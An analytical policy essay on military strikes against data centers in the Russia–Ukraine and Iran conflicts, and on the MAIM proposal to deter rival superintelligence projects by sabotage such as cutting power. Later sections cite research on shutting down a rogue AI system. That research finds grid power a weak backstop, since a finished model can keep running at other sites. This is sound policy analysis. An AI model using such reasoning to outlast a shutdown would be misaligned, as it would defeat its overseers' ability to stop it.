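### Ukraine's answer to the strikes on Kyiv

Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September, along with equipment belonging to the telecommunications companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one strike on September 23 disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow said the data centers were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. But according to Meduza, Russia also called the strikes a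 "mandatory digital detox", which sounds more like a taunt aimed at all internet users than a military justification.

Two weeks later, Ukraine began attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Overnight on October 7–8, drones started a fire at its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. They struck another in Kaluga on October 9 and a third in Vladimir on October 11. Of Yandex's six data centers, Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters.

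Ukraine may have wanted to weaken Russia's economy as well as retaliate. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a broader Ukrainian effort to do this by striking infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on.

On October 14, drones struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the city of Balakovo. The regional governor said the attack on the city had killed one person and damaged several apartment buildings. The Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point celebrated by telling Sberbank to "take the baton" from Yandex. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reported on October 23 that drones had also hit a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte. The attacks continued into November, according to FederalPress' *Восстановление после атак*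 (2026).

After the attack, the Russian company Yandex at first acknowledged only a "power outage" at one facility, without mentioning drones. A day later it called its data centers the company's "iron heart" and said it could not predict when the equipment would work again. It also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drones or missiles. Russia's digital development minister called the attack "unprecedented".

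Sberbank confirmed the attack on its Balakovo site but said all its services were working normally. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, cites commentators who took this as proof that the bank had protected its data centers better than Yandex had. A simpler explanation is that the site was unfinished, so few services depended on it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* says several server halls there were already operating, but the bank also had other data centers.

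### What stopped working, and for how long

After the strikes, many Yandex users could not check their email, call a taxi, order food or pay through Yandex Pay. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes one user who complained, "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food." Yandex replied that customers' money was safe but could not say when everything would work again.

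Other companies that rented space on Yandex's computers also had outages, including banks, shops, news sites and an online psychotherapy service. Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg had trouble too, as did services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. People in six other countries reported problems with Yandex's taxi and delivery apps.

According to BBC News Russian, as cited by Meduza, Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the others. But the drones shut down two and damaged a third within four days. Amazon had a similar problem in the Gulf. Spare capacity at other sites works well against accidents, because a fire or a cut cable rarely disables several data centers in the same week, but an enemy can choose to attack several.

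Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper's report that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. It adds that people in the industry expected servers and cloud services to become more expensive.

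On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% was lost, it said, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. The company said customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) says that in early December Yandex reported restoring 99.99% of access to files on Disk, its file storage service.

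All these figures come from Yandex, which has reason to sound optimistic because it wants to keep its customers. But it would gain little by inventing a permanent loss, so it probably lost at least as much data as it admits.

Restoration time is therefore harder to define for a data center than for a grid. Yandex's main services came back in three weeks, but its hardware might take half a year to replace, and some customers' files are permanently lost. After a blackout, a household can get the same electricity from a different power plant, but a company cannot recover its records if the only copy was on a burned disk.

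### What happened to the AI hardware

The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. Yandex uses them partly to train its AI models. The supercomputers run on Nvidia's A100, an American-designed chip released in 2020 that sanctions make hard for Russia to buy. The IT expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that Russian companies can still import such equipment, but only at high cost and through indirect routes, because they must first find a seller who is not afraid of sanctions.

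The New Voice of Ukraine reported in mid-October that the supercomputers were beyond repair. On October 26, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Each side had a reason to prefer its own version. Yandex's claim is more specific, and the company could inspect the machines, but its statement alone does not prove that they were unharmed.

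If Yandex was right, the strikes stopped the supercomputers for at least two weeks without destroying them. The company said they would resume training language models "once brought back online", so they were still offline on October 26. The supercomputers' shutdown was close to reversible disablement, though probably by luck, since the drones were wrecking the buildings around them.

Because the machines survived, Yandex could also move them somewhere safer, and it moved the most valuable ones in less than three weeks. Martin writes that data centers cannot pick up and move when threatened, which is true of the buildings but not always of the computers inside. An attacker who leaves the hardware intact to threaten it again may therefore find that the owner has moved it. This would be far harder for the owner of a much larger AI campus, who would need another site with enough power.

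At Balakovo, Sberbank was building a supercomputer that Russian state media had said would be the country's largest when it started up in 2027. The bank did not say whether the drones had damaged it.

Martin expects the attacks to set back Russian AI but to have little effect on the global competition, because Russia is so far behind. Sberbank puts the gap with the leading American and Chinese models at up to nine months, but a Kremlin-aligned university cited by Martin puts it at as much as three to five years. Sberbank is more likely to understate the gap because it sells a competing model.

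### No known strike on the power supply alone

None of the reported attacks was aimed only at a data center's electricity. The Amazon strikes interrupted power delivery but also damaged the buildings. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Yandex's first statement about Sasovo. The statement could be mistaken for an account of a blackout, but the drones had set the site on fire.

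The Balakovo attack comes closest to an exception. In a video from that night, nearby houses lose power after an explosion. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) suggests the drones may also have hit a grid facility in the same industrial area, and the New Voice of Ukraine says they may have targeted local substations. But photographs suggest the data center building was damaged too, so even if Ukraine attacked a substation on purpose, it did not rely on that alone.

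The Balakovo data center gets its electricity from a nearby nuclear power plant. Reuters found no reports of damage to that plant or to a hydroelectric plant in the area. When a data center depends on a nuclear plant, attacking its power supply may not be milder than attacking the data center itself.

The attackers had little reason to choose a milder attack, because they were already at war, their drones carried explosives, and lasting damage helped them more. Nobody in these wars has therefore tested whether a power cut alone would stop a data center, or whether its owner could tell that the attacker meant to spare the computers.

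### Retaliation in wars already under way

In both wars, an attack on one side's data centers led to an attack on the other's. The Ukrainian case is better documented, because Zelensky publicly cited the Russian strikes as the reason for Ukraine's attacks, which followed within about two weeks.

Russia's response to the Yandex strikes is harder to identify. Russian missiles struck Kyiv on October 13, and Zelensky said the main target was the CHP-4 power plant (Meduza's *Ukraine strikes a Sberbank data center in Russia* (2026)). This could have been revenge, but Russia had been attacking Kyiv's power supply since 2022 and would probably have done so anyway. The next day, Vladimir Putin held an unscheduled meeting on "information security", which the head of Sberbank attended. The Kremlin said the meeting was unrelated to the attacks on data centers, which is difficult to believe.

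The Yandex strikes caused no obvious escalation, but these exchanges are a poor guide to how Washington or Beijing would react to losing an AI data center in peacetime. Russia was already at war when the servers in Sasovo burned, so it did not have to decide whether to start one over them. It had also attacked Ukrainian data centers first, so it had few new ways to escalate in kind. A government at peace would have to decide whether to use force at all, and it might not know who had attacked.

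### When a data center is a lawful target

A data center, like a power station, is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage.

Iran's argument at least addresses this test. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the American military. CNN writes that Iran can "legitimately claim" data centers are military targets. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that a single site could hold military data and also serve ordinary businesses, and that data centers carry no label showing they hold military data.

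But a company's contract with an army does not turn all its property into military objectives. Iran would have to show, or at least have good reason to believe, that the particular building in Bahrain was being used for military work when the missiles hit it. The justification that CNN reports is about Amazon as a company. Reddie also said that to Iran, an Amazon site "might as well have an American flag painted all over it." This association with the United States helps explain why Iran would want to attack the site, but does not make it a lawful target.

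Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, because cloud companies do not publish where they store military customers' data, and software can move it between buildings within minutes. This secrecy protects the military customer but puts the other customers at risk, since an attacker can plausibly suspect any of the company's buildings of holding military data.

Backups also make it harder to show that attacking a data center brings a military advantage. If the American military could switch to another region when the Bahrain site burned, destroying that site would have gained Iran little, while a small business without a backup would have lost all its data. Iran could reply that moving the work takes time and that attacking several sites would use up the spare capacity, as happened to Yandex. This argument supports a coordinated attack during a battle better than it supports one isolated strike.

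Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centers supported the armed forces is similar and needs the same evidence. The claim is plausible for some of them, since a country fighting for its survival probably uses civilian networks for military work. Calling the attacks a "digital detox" weakens the argument, because it suggests that cutting off civilians was part of the purpose.

Ukraine's public justification, that Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers, is legally the weakest of the three. Such attacks do not make a Russian data center a military objective, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which both countries have joined, forbids attacks on civilian objects in reprisal. Ukraine would have to argue that the sites contributed to the Russian war effort, and it may be able to. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that the Balakovo center was due to host services for GosTech, the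 Russian government's cloud platform. But a government platform may handle civilian work such as passports and taxes, and services that were only planned were not yet helping the army.

Zelensky also suggested that social media had been less hateful since the strikes because there were fewer Russian bots. Some cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic had dropped to 49% of its usual level, though Martin notes that others soon disputed the claim. Even if bot traffic did fall, spreading propaganda is not usually enough to make a building a military objective.

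Mehdi Paryavi, an adviser to the United Nations and the founder of a data center think tank, argues that data centers that train AI have become high-priority targets, partly because armies use AI to make drones more precise (Kitson 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). A data center running software that guides drones in the current war probably qualifies as a military target under the law. Training a commercial chatbot that an army might someday adapt is much further from military action, and the legal test is the advantage an attack offers now.

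The Pentagon's law of war manual takes a broader view of which economic targets are lawful than most governments do. It allows attacks on some objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, so a state could try to use the same reasoning to justify attacking a technology company that keeps the economy running. The International Committee of the Red Cross rejects this approach. If governments accepted it for data centers, few large ones would be safe in wartime, because so many businesses depend on them.

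The possible harm to civilians is also unusually hard to estimate. Most of the services Russians lost in October were conveniences such as taxis, and a commander could give their loss little weight. But a person with diabetes who loses the use of a glucose monitor could be in danger, and an attacker would have trouble finding out in advance that such a service depended on a particular building. Lawyers also disagree on how to count lost data. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts did not consider data an "object" in the legal sense, so destroying it would not by itself count as damage.

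### Investors and the next Iranian threat

Before the war, the Gulf states had hoped to become the third center of AI after the United States and China. According to CNN, six of them had promised AI investments with the United States worth over $2 trillion and had to give up comparable Chinese technology in return. This tied their AI industry to one side of the conflict. Helima Croft, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, said the attacks and threats undermined confidence in the region as a place to invest in AI.

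The largest project is Stargate UAE, an AI campus whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Its planners first envisioned a ten-square-mile site. Iran has threatened it by name, and in September Reuters reported, citing sources, that the UAE was revising its AI data center plans after the Iranian attacks. Tangermann presents the revision as an official announcement, which the sourcing does not support. Martin says only that the project is reportedly under review, so it is unclear whether the UAE will shrink the campus, move parts of it or protect it better.

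Data centers would be difficult to protect. Paryavi suggests building them underground or in reinforced bunkers, or defending them with missile interceptors, but concedes that this could slow the growth of AI. He estimates that a single large facility costs up to $25 billion even without these protections. Philip Wray, who heads property insurance at MSIG USA, told CNN that there is not much anyone can do to harden data centers, which he described as basically giant warehouses full of expensive equipment.

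The attacks have made the Gulf a more expensive and less certain place to build. Insurance costs more, and some companies cannot get it at all. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said some clients were reconsidering whether to build. But there is no evidence yet of a general withdrawal. The Gulf governments have plenty of money and remain committed to AI, and AWS has promised to replace its damaged equipment.

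In October, Iran's security chief warned that if the fighting resumed, Iran would target data centers and the undersea cables connecting them. Companies took a risk by ignoring such threats in March, and they have more reason to believe this one. The warning is also conditional, which gives the Gulf governments a motive to keep urging Washington not to resume the war. It requires no action from Iran while the fighting is paused, but it can still affect where companies build, because a data center has to stay safe for many years to pay for itself.

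## Proposals to stop AI development by cutting a data center's power

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in wars that had already begun. In March 2025, a year before the first of those strikes, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that governments deter each other by threatening rival AI projects. Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

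Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it alone might dominate every other country, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that a government expecting sabotage would have little reason to start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM is mainly coercion by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail.

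### Where power plants come on the ladder

The paper lists possible attacks from least to most severe. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as hackers quietly degrading a model while it trains. If that was not enough, they could turn to overt cyberattacks, and the paper gives "nearby power plants" as one possible target. The next step would be missile strikes on the data center itself, though the authors think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is a wider conflict, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

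Interference with power plants therefore ranks between covert sabotage and missile strikes, but the passage mentions only hacking. In it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not say how long the power should stay off or whether the generators should survive. Both matter, since the hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 broke no transformers, but those who returned in 2016 may have been trying to.

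A power plant near a data center usually has other customers. The authors recommend building large AI data centers far from cities so that an attack would not endanger city residents. This would also help protect residents from the effects of a power cut if the remote site had its own supply, but not if it shared a grid with a city.

The paper presents MAIM both as a prediction and as a goal. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates the claim that rivals will sabotage each other by default from the claim that governments should try to make this arrangement stable. Someone could accept the first claim without the second. IAPS also notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because China can hope to compete in AI and Russia cannot.

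Little public evidence supports the prediction so far. No government is publicly known to have cut the power to a rival's AI project in peacetime, and fear of sabotage has not visibly slowed the leading developers. Supporters can reply that nobody has yet made the kind of bid for dominance that would provoke an attack.

### Knowing when to act

A government that relies on sabotage has to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Satellites can show a large building and its power lines, but not whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A government that misjudges this could wait until it is too late, or cut power to a harmless business and start a needless crisis.

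The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, makes a related criticism in *Refining MAIM*. It argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. A nuclear test is a distinct event that instruments can detect from far away, but AI models improve gradually, so it is not obvious which improvement would justify an attack.

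Even evaluators who can test the models openly have trouble measuring their capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Their evidence concerns public models, whereas a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge an unreleased one, probably from stolen documents and intercepted messages.

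Hendrycks answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an AI Frontiers article he wrote with Adam Khoja. The article describes security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", which makes their secrets easier to steal. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not depend on spies alone.

Companies' security is lax now, but that is a poor basis for long-term deterrence because they can improve it, and the threat of sabotage gives them a strong reason to do so. Inspections would be more reliable, though a government that could negotiate them might also be able to negotiate limits on AI without threatening to cut power.

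### The pressure to act first

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country that waits can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, expresses this as a threshold, the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile.

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before they can be used, D is the loss from the nuclear war that follows if it does not, and I is a fixed loss. If I is small enough to ignore, the prize must be worth nine times D when the strike has a one-in-ten chance of working, but only a ninth of D when the chance is nine in ten. Missiles that can survive an attack keep π low, so both sides can wait.

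The paper then argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human abilities generally, has no such safeguard. If the leader succeeds and controls its AI, it dominates the other side completely, and the other side can no longer retaliate. If the leader loses control, both sides suffer the disaster. Waiting is dangerous in both cases, so each side has a reason to act early.

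The model makes the strong assumption that the winner takes everything. If AGI gave its first owner only a large advantage for a year or two, the country in second place would have something to lose by starting a war, and more reason to wait. But governments act on what they believe, and MAIM is meant for governments that believe the winner would take nearly everything.

In one respect, MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing retaliation. A government can wait for a nuclear missile to explode before retaliating, but under MAIM it has to attack before the rival succeeds. It must therefore act on an estimate, while still unsure what the rival's training run will produce.

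Some critics doubt that any government would dare to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI comes close to giving one country decisive military power, the others will find sabotage easy to justify as self-preservation. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the situation safer, because the more certain a government is that it will have to attack eventually, the more it may prefer to attack early, before its rival has prepared.

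### Dispersal, and what is left if it works

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can prevent AI progress. A data center's owner might spread the work over many sites, put it underground, or move it after the first attack, as Yandex did with its supercomputers in October 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that their owners cannot easily bury them.

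Their answer addresses hiding better than dispersal. A developer can divide one training run among several buildings if the links between them are fast enough. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across more than one data center. The buildings would still be big and visible, but an attacker would have to black out several places, perhaps on different parts of the grid. Each additional blackout would leave more bystanders without power.

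Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train one. A power cut at the training site might delay the next model while the current one keeps running elsewhere. If the current model is already helping with AI research, that research could continue through the blackout.

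*Superintelligence Strategy* puts attacks on power plants in the middle of its escalation ladder partly to give governments an option short of missiles. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, a "dangerously unstable situation". Better backup power and separate generators would make that situation more likely, even if their owners installed them only to protect against storms.

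Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have drawn a nearly opposite conclusion about resilience. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the MAIM proposal soon after it appeared. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and be less tempting. They draw on the Cold War, when forces that could survive a first strike gave both superpowers less reason to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

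Both arguments could be right about different rivals. A resilient target gives a rival one more reason not to attack if it thinks it could accept coming second. But for a rival that thinks coming second would end its independence, resilience removes the milder options and leaves only missile strikes. Mazarr's assurances are meant for this second kind of rival, but they would be hard to give convincingly during an all-out race.

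### 1,500 megawatts in Northern Virginia

How useful it is to cut a data center's power depends on what happens inside when the grid fails. Both the computers and their cooling equipment need electricity. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, describes the usual protection. Batteries immediately take over and power the computers through a brief disturbance, or until backup generators start if the grid stays down. Some sites use a flywheel instead of batteries.

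NERC investigated an accident that began at about seven in the evening on July 10, 2024, when a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. The voltage nearby dipped several times, each time for less than a tenth of a second. The grid's protection worked properly, but data centers using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power at roughly the same time. Their combined demand was more than a quarter of Iraq's peak in 1990. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts their number at 60 and locates them in Northern Virginia, the busiest data center market in the world.

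The data centers' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected them to protect the computers. The disturbance lasted less than a minute and a half, but about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours because many sites remain on backup until someone switches them back by hand.

This suddenly left the grid with too much electricity, the opposite of the usual problem in a blackout. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down. Data Center Dynamics writes that the surge could have led to blackouts across Virginia if nobody had acted, but NERC reports that neither voltage nor frequency reached a level that threatened reliability. NERC's account is probably the better guide to how close the grid came to failing that evening, though NERC also warns that the danger will increase as data centers grow.

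On the morning of July 22, 2026, a line fault in the same utility's territory caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power, two and a half times as much as in 2024. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. According to PJM, the utility's preliminary finding is that a mechanical failure took the line out of service. A similar event occurred in February 2025.

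None of these disturbances came from an attack on the grid, and all were far smaller than a national blackout. But they suggest that a data center may keep running when its outside supply fails, while the sudden change endangers everyone else's supply. An attack meant to stop only the computers could black out the surrounding area and leave the computers running.

Colgan and colleagues studied a case in which the American government tries to shut down a dangerous AI system on its own territory, which ought to be much easier than sabotage. They conclude that grid power is "at best a weak backstop", citing two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost the grid. They list six escalating responses, starting with monitoring the AI and ending with cutting its electricity, which they put last because it is the least precise and most costly.

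Some of the obstacles they describe would not apply to a foreign attacker. They think American officials could not cut the power quickly enough within the law, but a saboteur would not wait for legal approval. However, officials could send someone to turn off the generators after cutting the grid connection. A foreign government that caused a blackout from a distance would have to wait for the generators to run out of fuel, and trucks could bring more.

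### Starting again from a checkpoint

If the backup supply fails or the owner has not bought enough of it, the computers stop. A company serving customers begins to take losses immediately, while the damage to a training run depends mostly on how recently the developer saved its work.

Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model as the model processes its training data. Thousands of chips share the work and have to stay synchronized. At regular intervals the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of those numbers and whatever else it needs to resume from the same point. After a crash, engineers load the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since. If they save once an hour, a power cut destroys at most about an hour of progress, no matter how long the run has lasted.

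Developers do this because large training runs often fail even when nobody attacks them. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected failures interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day. The computers still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Most of those failures involved a few faulty parts, so they were much easier to recover from than a blackout of the whole site, but a team with that much practice at recovering would not lose a three-month run to a power cut.

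Restarting a whole site takes longer than replacing a chip. Staff have to restore the cooling and the network before the computers, and some machines that worked before the outage may not start again. To resume training from its checkpoints, the developer also needs them to have survived. At Yandex and Amazon, the customers who permanently lost data were those whose only copies were in the damaged buildings. A power cut that leaves the storage intact does not usually destroy data, and a developer can keep another copy somewhere else.

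### Generators on site and transformers on order

Cutting off the grid would not stop a data center that makes its own electricity, and might not interrupt AI training there at all. Some developers have built gas-fired power plants beside their AI campuses because the local utility could not connect them soon enough. Unlike emergency generators, these plants run all the time and may supply most or all of the campus's power.

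To cut power to a data center campus supplied directly by a power plant, an attacker would have to interfere with the plant itself. This could spare other electricity customers if the plant served nobody else. It could also do more lasting damage, because repairing generating equipment usually takes much longer than closing breakers to restore power.

Damage to large transformers would also make an attack harder to reverse. In recent years American buyers have often had to wait two years or more for one, and the growth of data centers has added to the demand. An owner might find a spare or borrow one, as somebody evidently did in Nasiriyah, but a very large AI campus may need equipment that few other customers have. If a power cut meant to last a day burned the campus's transformers, the training might have to move elsewhere or wait for years.

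### How much time an outage would cost

The earlier wars provide rough lengths for three kinds of outage. Serbian crews needed 15 hours to clear enough fiber after the first filament strike, Nasiriyah took 30 days to regain full power after its transformers burned, and American analysts estimated that repairing a bombed transformer yard in Iraq would take about a year. Suppose each outage struck 60 days into a developer's planned 90-day training run, at a site with no working backup power, and that the developer saves frequent checkpoints but cannot move the work elsewhere.

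The delay can also be compared with the pace of AI progress, which METR measures by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of the newest models would grow by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6 over a delay of *m* months.

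| Length of outage | Delay as a share of a 90-day run | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 33% | 21% |
| 1 year | 406% | about tenfold |

The 15-hour outage would delay the run by only 28 hours, or 1.3% of its length, even if the developer lost another hour of work and took 12 more to restart. A month's delay would take about 26 such outages, one every two or three days until the run finished. By then the owner would surely have bought generators, and few governments would still regard the power cuts as temporary.

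A 30-day outage would set a developer back about a month, but how much that matters depends on the developer's lead. A developer six months ahead would still be five months ahead, while one with a two-week lead would fall behind. The delay would be temporary either way, so the attacker would need to use the month for something, such as catching up or getting the other government to negotiate.

Only the year-long outage would change the race by itself. If a developer made no progress for a year, its competitors' models would have time horizons ten times as long as the model it was training, which would then be hardly worth finishing. But an outage that long means the attacker has destroyed major equipment, so it is no longer reversible disablement. The developer would also have plenty of time to rent computers elsewhere, so the 406% figure is more an upper limit than a forecast.

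The comparison with time horizons also exaggerates the loss because the growth figures would apply only if a whole country or company stopped making progress. During a local blackout, researchers could keep improving their methods, and their colleagues at other sites could keep training models. But a developer with most of its computing power in one place could be delayed for longer than the outage itself, because other projects would be waiting for the same machines when power returned.

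The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would make the one-year growth factor about 8 to 13, and the 30-day growth 19 to 23%. The time horizons were much less certain, but these growth figures would not change if all the horizons were too high or too low by the same proportion. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

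All of this assumes that the attacker's own AI projects keep running. Under MAIM, the victim could retaliate in kind, and *Against racing to AGI* observes that mutual deterrence slows both sides. If each government blacked out the other's main training site for 30 days, both would lose a third of a 90-day run and the gap between them would stay the same, though a third country might gain on both.

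## Recoverable pressure or economic war: how a power cut would be read

When a government cuts the power to a rival's AI data center, the rival has to guess how long the attacker intends the outage to last, probably while its own engineers are still looking for the fault. It could conclude that the attacker wants something specific and has left everything repairable, or that an economic war has begun. No government is publicly known to have had to make this judgment about an AI project in peacetime, so the evidence comes from surveys, wargames and earlier wars.

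### The case for recoverable pressure

Suppose hackers cut the power supply to a remote campus that only trains AI models, and its backup power fails too. The computers stop, but no equipment burns, and the developer can resume from its last checkpoint. Even if the power stays off for 15 hours and restarting the site takes another 12, a 90-day training run finishes little more than a day late. Probably nobody dies, because no hospital or water plant shares the supply.

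Hackers who still control the switches could also restore the power once the other government meets their terms, which an attacker who scattered filaments cannot do. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, describes Max Smeets and Herbert Lin's argument that this control may encourage the victim to comply, because the victim knows that backing down can restore the previous situation. He also quotes American military doctrine, which says that effects the attacker can end or undo "may represent a lower risk of undesired consequences", including retaliation. Fischerkeller disagrees, at least about crises.

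The victim's engineers can also see within hours that the attacker held back, because the transformers are intact. Destroying them might have stopped the site for a year or more, so an attacker that could have done so gave up an advantage by sparing them. This makes the restraint more convincing than a statement about limited aims, which an attacker can issue without giving up anything.

### The case for economic war

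Many data centers do more than train AI, which is why the strikes on Yandex interrupted payments and email. Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the Yandex sites hosted everyday cloud services and ran AI systems. An attacker could not stop only the AI work at such a site by cutting the power.

Households may also share the grid. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argued that the harm from an American cyberattack on Russia's grid would fall mostly on civilians and businesses, and hardest on people who depend on hospitals or cannot afford backup power.

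The victim also has to act before it knows how the outage will end. If the blackout is the first step of a larger attack, a government that waits to see whether the power returns may lose its chance to respond.

The time lost in a power cut can't be recovered when the power returns. If two countries are racing to build the same technology, a month's delay could make one of them lose its lead even if every machine survives. A government that expected the winner to dominate might see the power cut as an attempt to decide the race permanently, and therefore as worse than economic war.

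Finally, many investors have bet on AI. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The bank said in late November that some share prices still looked "stretched" and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. An attack that showed a foreign government could switch off a major AI site would give investors a reason to doubt those profits everywhere, though the bank was not writing about sabotage. Share prices could fall within minutes and stay down after power returned. The attacker's own investors would probably lose money too, which gives it some reason for caution.

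Reading a power cut as recoverable pressure is most plausible when the target is a remote campus that only trains models and has its own power supply, and least plausible when it is a cloud site on a city's grid. A single outage at the remote campus would hardly be a campaign against a whole economy. But the argument about lost time still applies there, because it does not depend on harm outside the site.

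### Surveys of public reaction

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people care how an attack is carried out when its effects are the same. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and had each read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. The harm varied too. When a cyberattack had killed thousands of people, 42% supported airstrikes in response, compared with 55% after a conventional attack with the same consequences and 62% after a nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider published the full study in 2019 and describe the results in Good Authority, a political science publication.

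The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is somewhat reassuring for an attacker, but only if it cuts the power by hacking. Filaments are delivered by aircraft or missile, so the public might react to them as it would to an airstrike, however short the outage. The 42% figure is a poor guide to how people would react to a harmless blackout, because the respondents had read about thousands of deaths.

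Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the gap. People may not yet be able to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. A hacker is also harder to identify than a bomber, and deaths from a failed grid or water supply come days later, without the bombs that cause instinctive fear. If lack of imagination is the main reason, the public's restraint could fade after the first deadly attack.

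Other researchers have found that restraint weakens as the damage grows. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans supported retaliating in kind against cyberattacks but would go further as deaths and economic losses mounted. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once to show how much each one matters. According to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), people chose the same level of retaliation for billions of dollars of damage as for several deaths. The reason given for the attack, and whether it hit a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less than the fact that it had happened.

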